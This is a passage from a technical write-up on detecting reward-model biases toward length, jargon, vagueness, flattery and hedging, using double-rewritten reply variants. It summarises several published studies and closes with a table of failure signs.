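The largest practical obstacle is that the formula requires true utilities. As a stand-in, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and using its scores to judge models trained on parts of it. This approach is reasonable for testing how much a method learns from limited data, but it can't reveal a distortion in the dataset, such as pooled disagreement, because the stand-in learns the same distortion. Average approval ratings are a better stand-in for a sweep, if people treat the steps of the rating scale as equal.

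### Versions that differ in only one way

The test depends on the versions, which developers usually get by asking a language model to rewrite a reply, as VALUESCOPE did with Reddit comments. Rewriting often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show this with a movie review full of typos that began "It wsa great to see". They asked for a version that didn't start with a vowel. The rewriter also fixed the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be misread as a penalty for starting with a vowel.

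They solve this by rewriting the rewrite. When they asked for a second rewrite that started with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As they added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while comparisons with the originals became increasingly wrong.

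On real reward models, this method gave smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short replies. The results also suggested that one reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and might have started penalizing complexity.

The equivalent in a sweep is to put every version through the rewriter, including the one that keeps the original length, and leave the original out of the curve. The proof that double rewriting works requires the unintended changes to be the same in both directions and to affect the reward independently of the attribute under study. Length may violate the first condition, since lengthening a reply tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove some. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports a difference between directions for rewriting in general. A language model rated the quality of simple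 rewrites at an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. A more guided procedure narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 and 9.32.

Automatic checks can remove the worst rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses rewrites to train reward models, discards any that share too few words with the original and, in some subjects, any that change the original's numbers. People should still read a sample of the rewrites, because a rewrite can keep every number and lose an important caveat.

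### What tests of real reward models have found

Most published tests compare only two levels of an attribute. They can show which level a reward model scores higher, but not where the reward peaks or how wide the peak is.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make replies longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases.

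The clearest errors involved jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' rankings differed from people's more than half the time and favored the technical or vague version far more often. These are errors of location, since the reward rises with jargon and vagueness while people's approval falls. The models also scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, but that was mostly not an error, because people usually preferred it too.

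An average can hide errors on individual prompts. For flattery, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, which suggests that they misplaced the preferred point on many prompts, in both directions. Their average lean still looked about right because they chose the flattering reply only slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the reply with more of an attribute was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Such pairs teach a reward model that less is always better, which is wrong for an attribute that people want in moderation. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so they reflected neither the improvements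 nor the overcorrection.

Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to test how answer length affects reward models. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a long correct answer (477 words). The older reward model performed at chance when comparing the concise correct answer with the incorrect one, but it usually ranked the long correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite problem and ranked the incorrect answer first more often when the correct one was long.

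The older model's reward seems to be centered on the wrong length, because it rises with length where extra words add nothing. The newer models' rewards are more likely to be too strict about length. Many people would prefer a 171-word answer to a 477-word one for a school problem, so some penalty for the longer answer is justified, but it shouldn't outweigh getting the answer right.

The reward models made both kinds of error in the test of caution. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models are right to prefer a direct answer when it is correct, but they penalize the hedge too much. They also preferred incorrect answers without the hedge to incorrect answers with it, so their preferred level of caution is wrong in that case.

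More recent reward models still have trouble when style and substance conflict. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BiasReducer*, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of Chatbot Arena responses selected for such conflicts. The models agreed with the human choice in only 20% to 51% of pairs. These results don't show whether the models preferred the wrong style or just gave style too much weight.

BiasReducer edits the last layer of a reward model to make its score depend less on attributes such as length and confidence. It chooses the edit that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a limit. These edits raised agreement on the conflicting pairs by an average of 18 points, which again shows that a reward can change substantially with little effect on its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

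Corrections like these reduce strictness toward zero instead of matching it to how strict people are. This suits padding, but not a length that people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of two common corrections for length bias. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line. This describes the bias better, but subtracting the whole curve could also remove a real preference for a middle length.

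### Signs of each failure

| Failure | Sign in the sweep | Data that would settle the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong peak | Reward keeps rising after approval has started to fall | Comparisons on both sides of the approval peak |
| False width from pooled disagreement | Reward is flat in the middle and steep at the ends, while each person's approval has a narrow peak somewhere in the flat part | A separate sweep for each person, and labels that record who gave them |
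| False strictness from very consistent labelers | The peaks match, but the converted reward falls faster than approval | Repeated judgments of length pairs and of yardstick pairs, to compare how consistent people are on each |
| Missing zero level | The score at which half the reviewers accept a reply differs from prompt to prompt | Acceptability labels on several prompts |
| A rewrite that changed more than one thing | A reply rewritten to 400 words and back to 200 gets a different score from a version rewritten once at 200 words | A second rewriter, versions written by people, and a check of the facts in each version |

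False strictness can arise if labelers are more consistent about length, which is visible at a glance, than about factual errors, which may take checking. If they are unusually consistent about both, to the same degree, the reward's overall scale will be too large. Converting the reward to approval points hides this, but developers can compensate by raising the drift penalty.

It makes sense to check the rewrites first, because faulty ones can produce the same results as the other failures. For example, if the longer versions contain extra useful facts, the reward may keep rising with length even though the reward model has learned the right preferred length. Raters who notice the added facts should also rate the longer versions higher, but a hurried rater may notice only the length.
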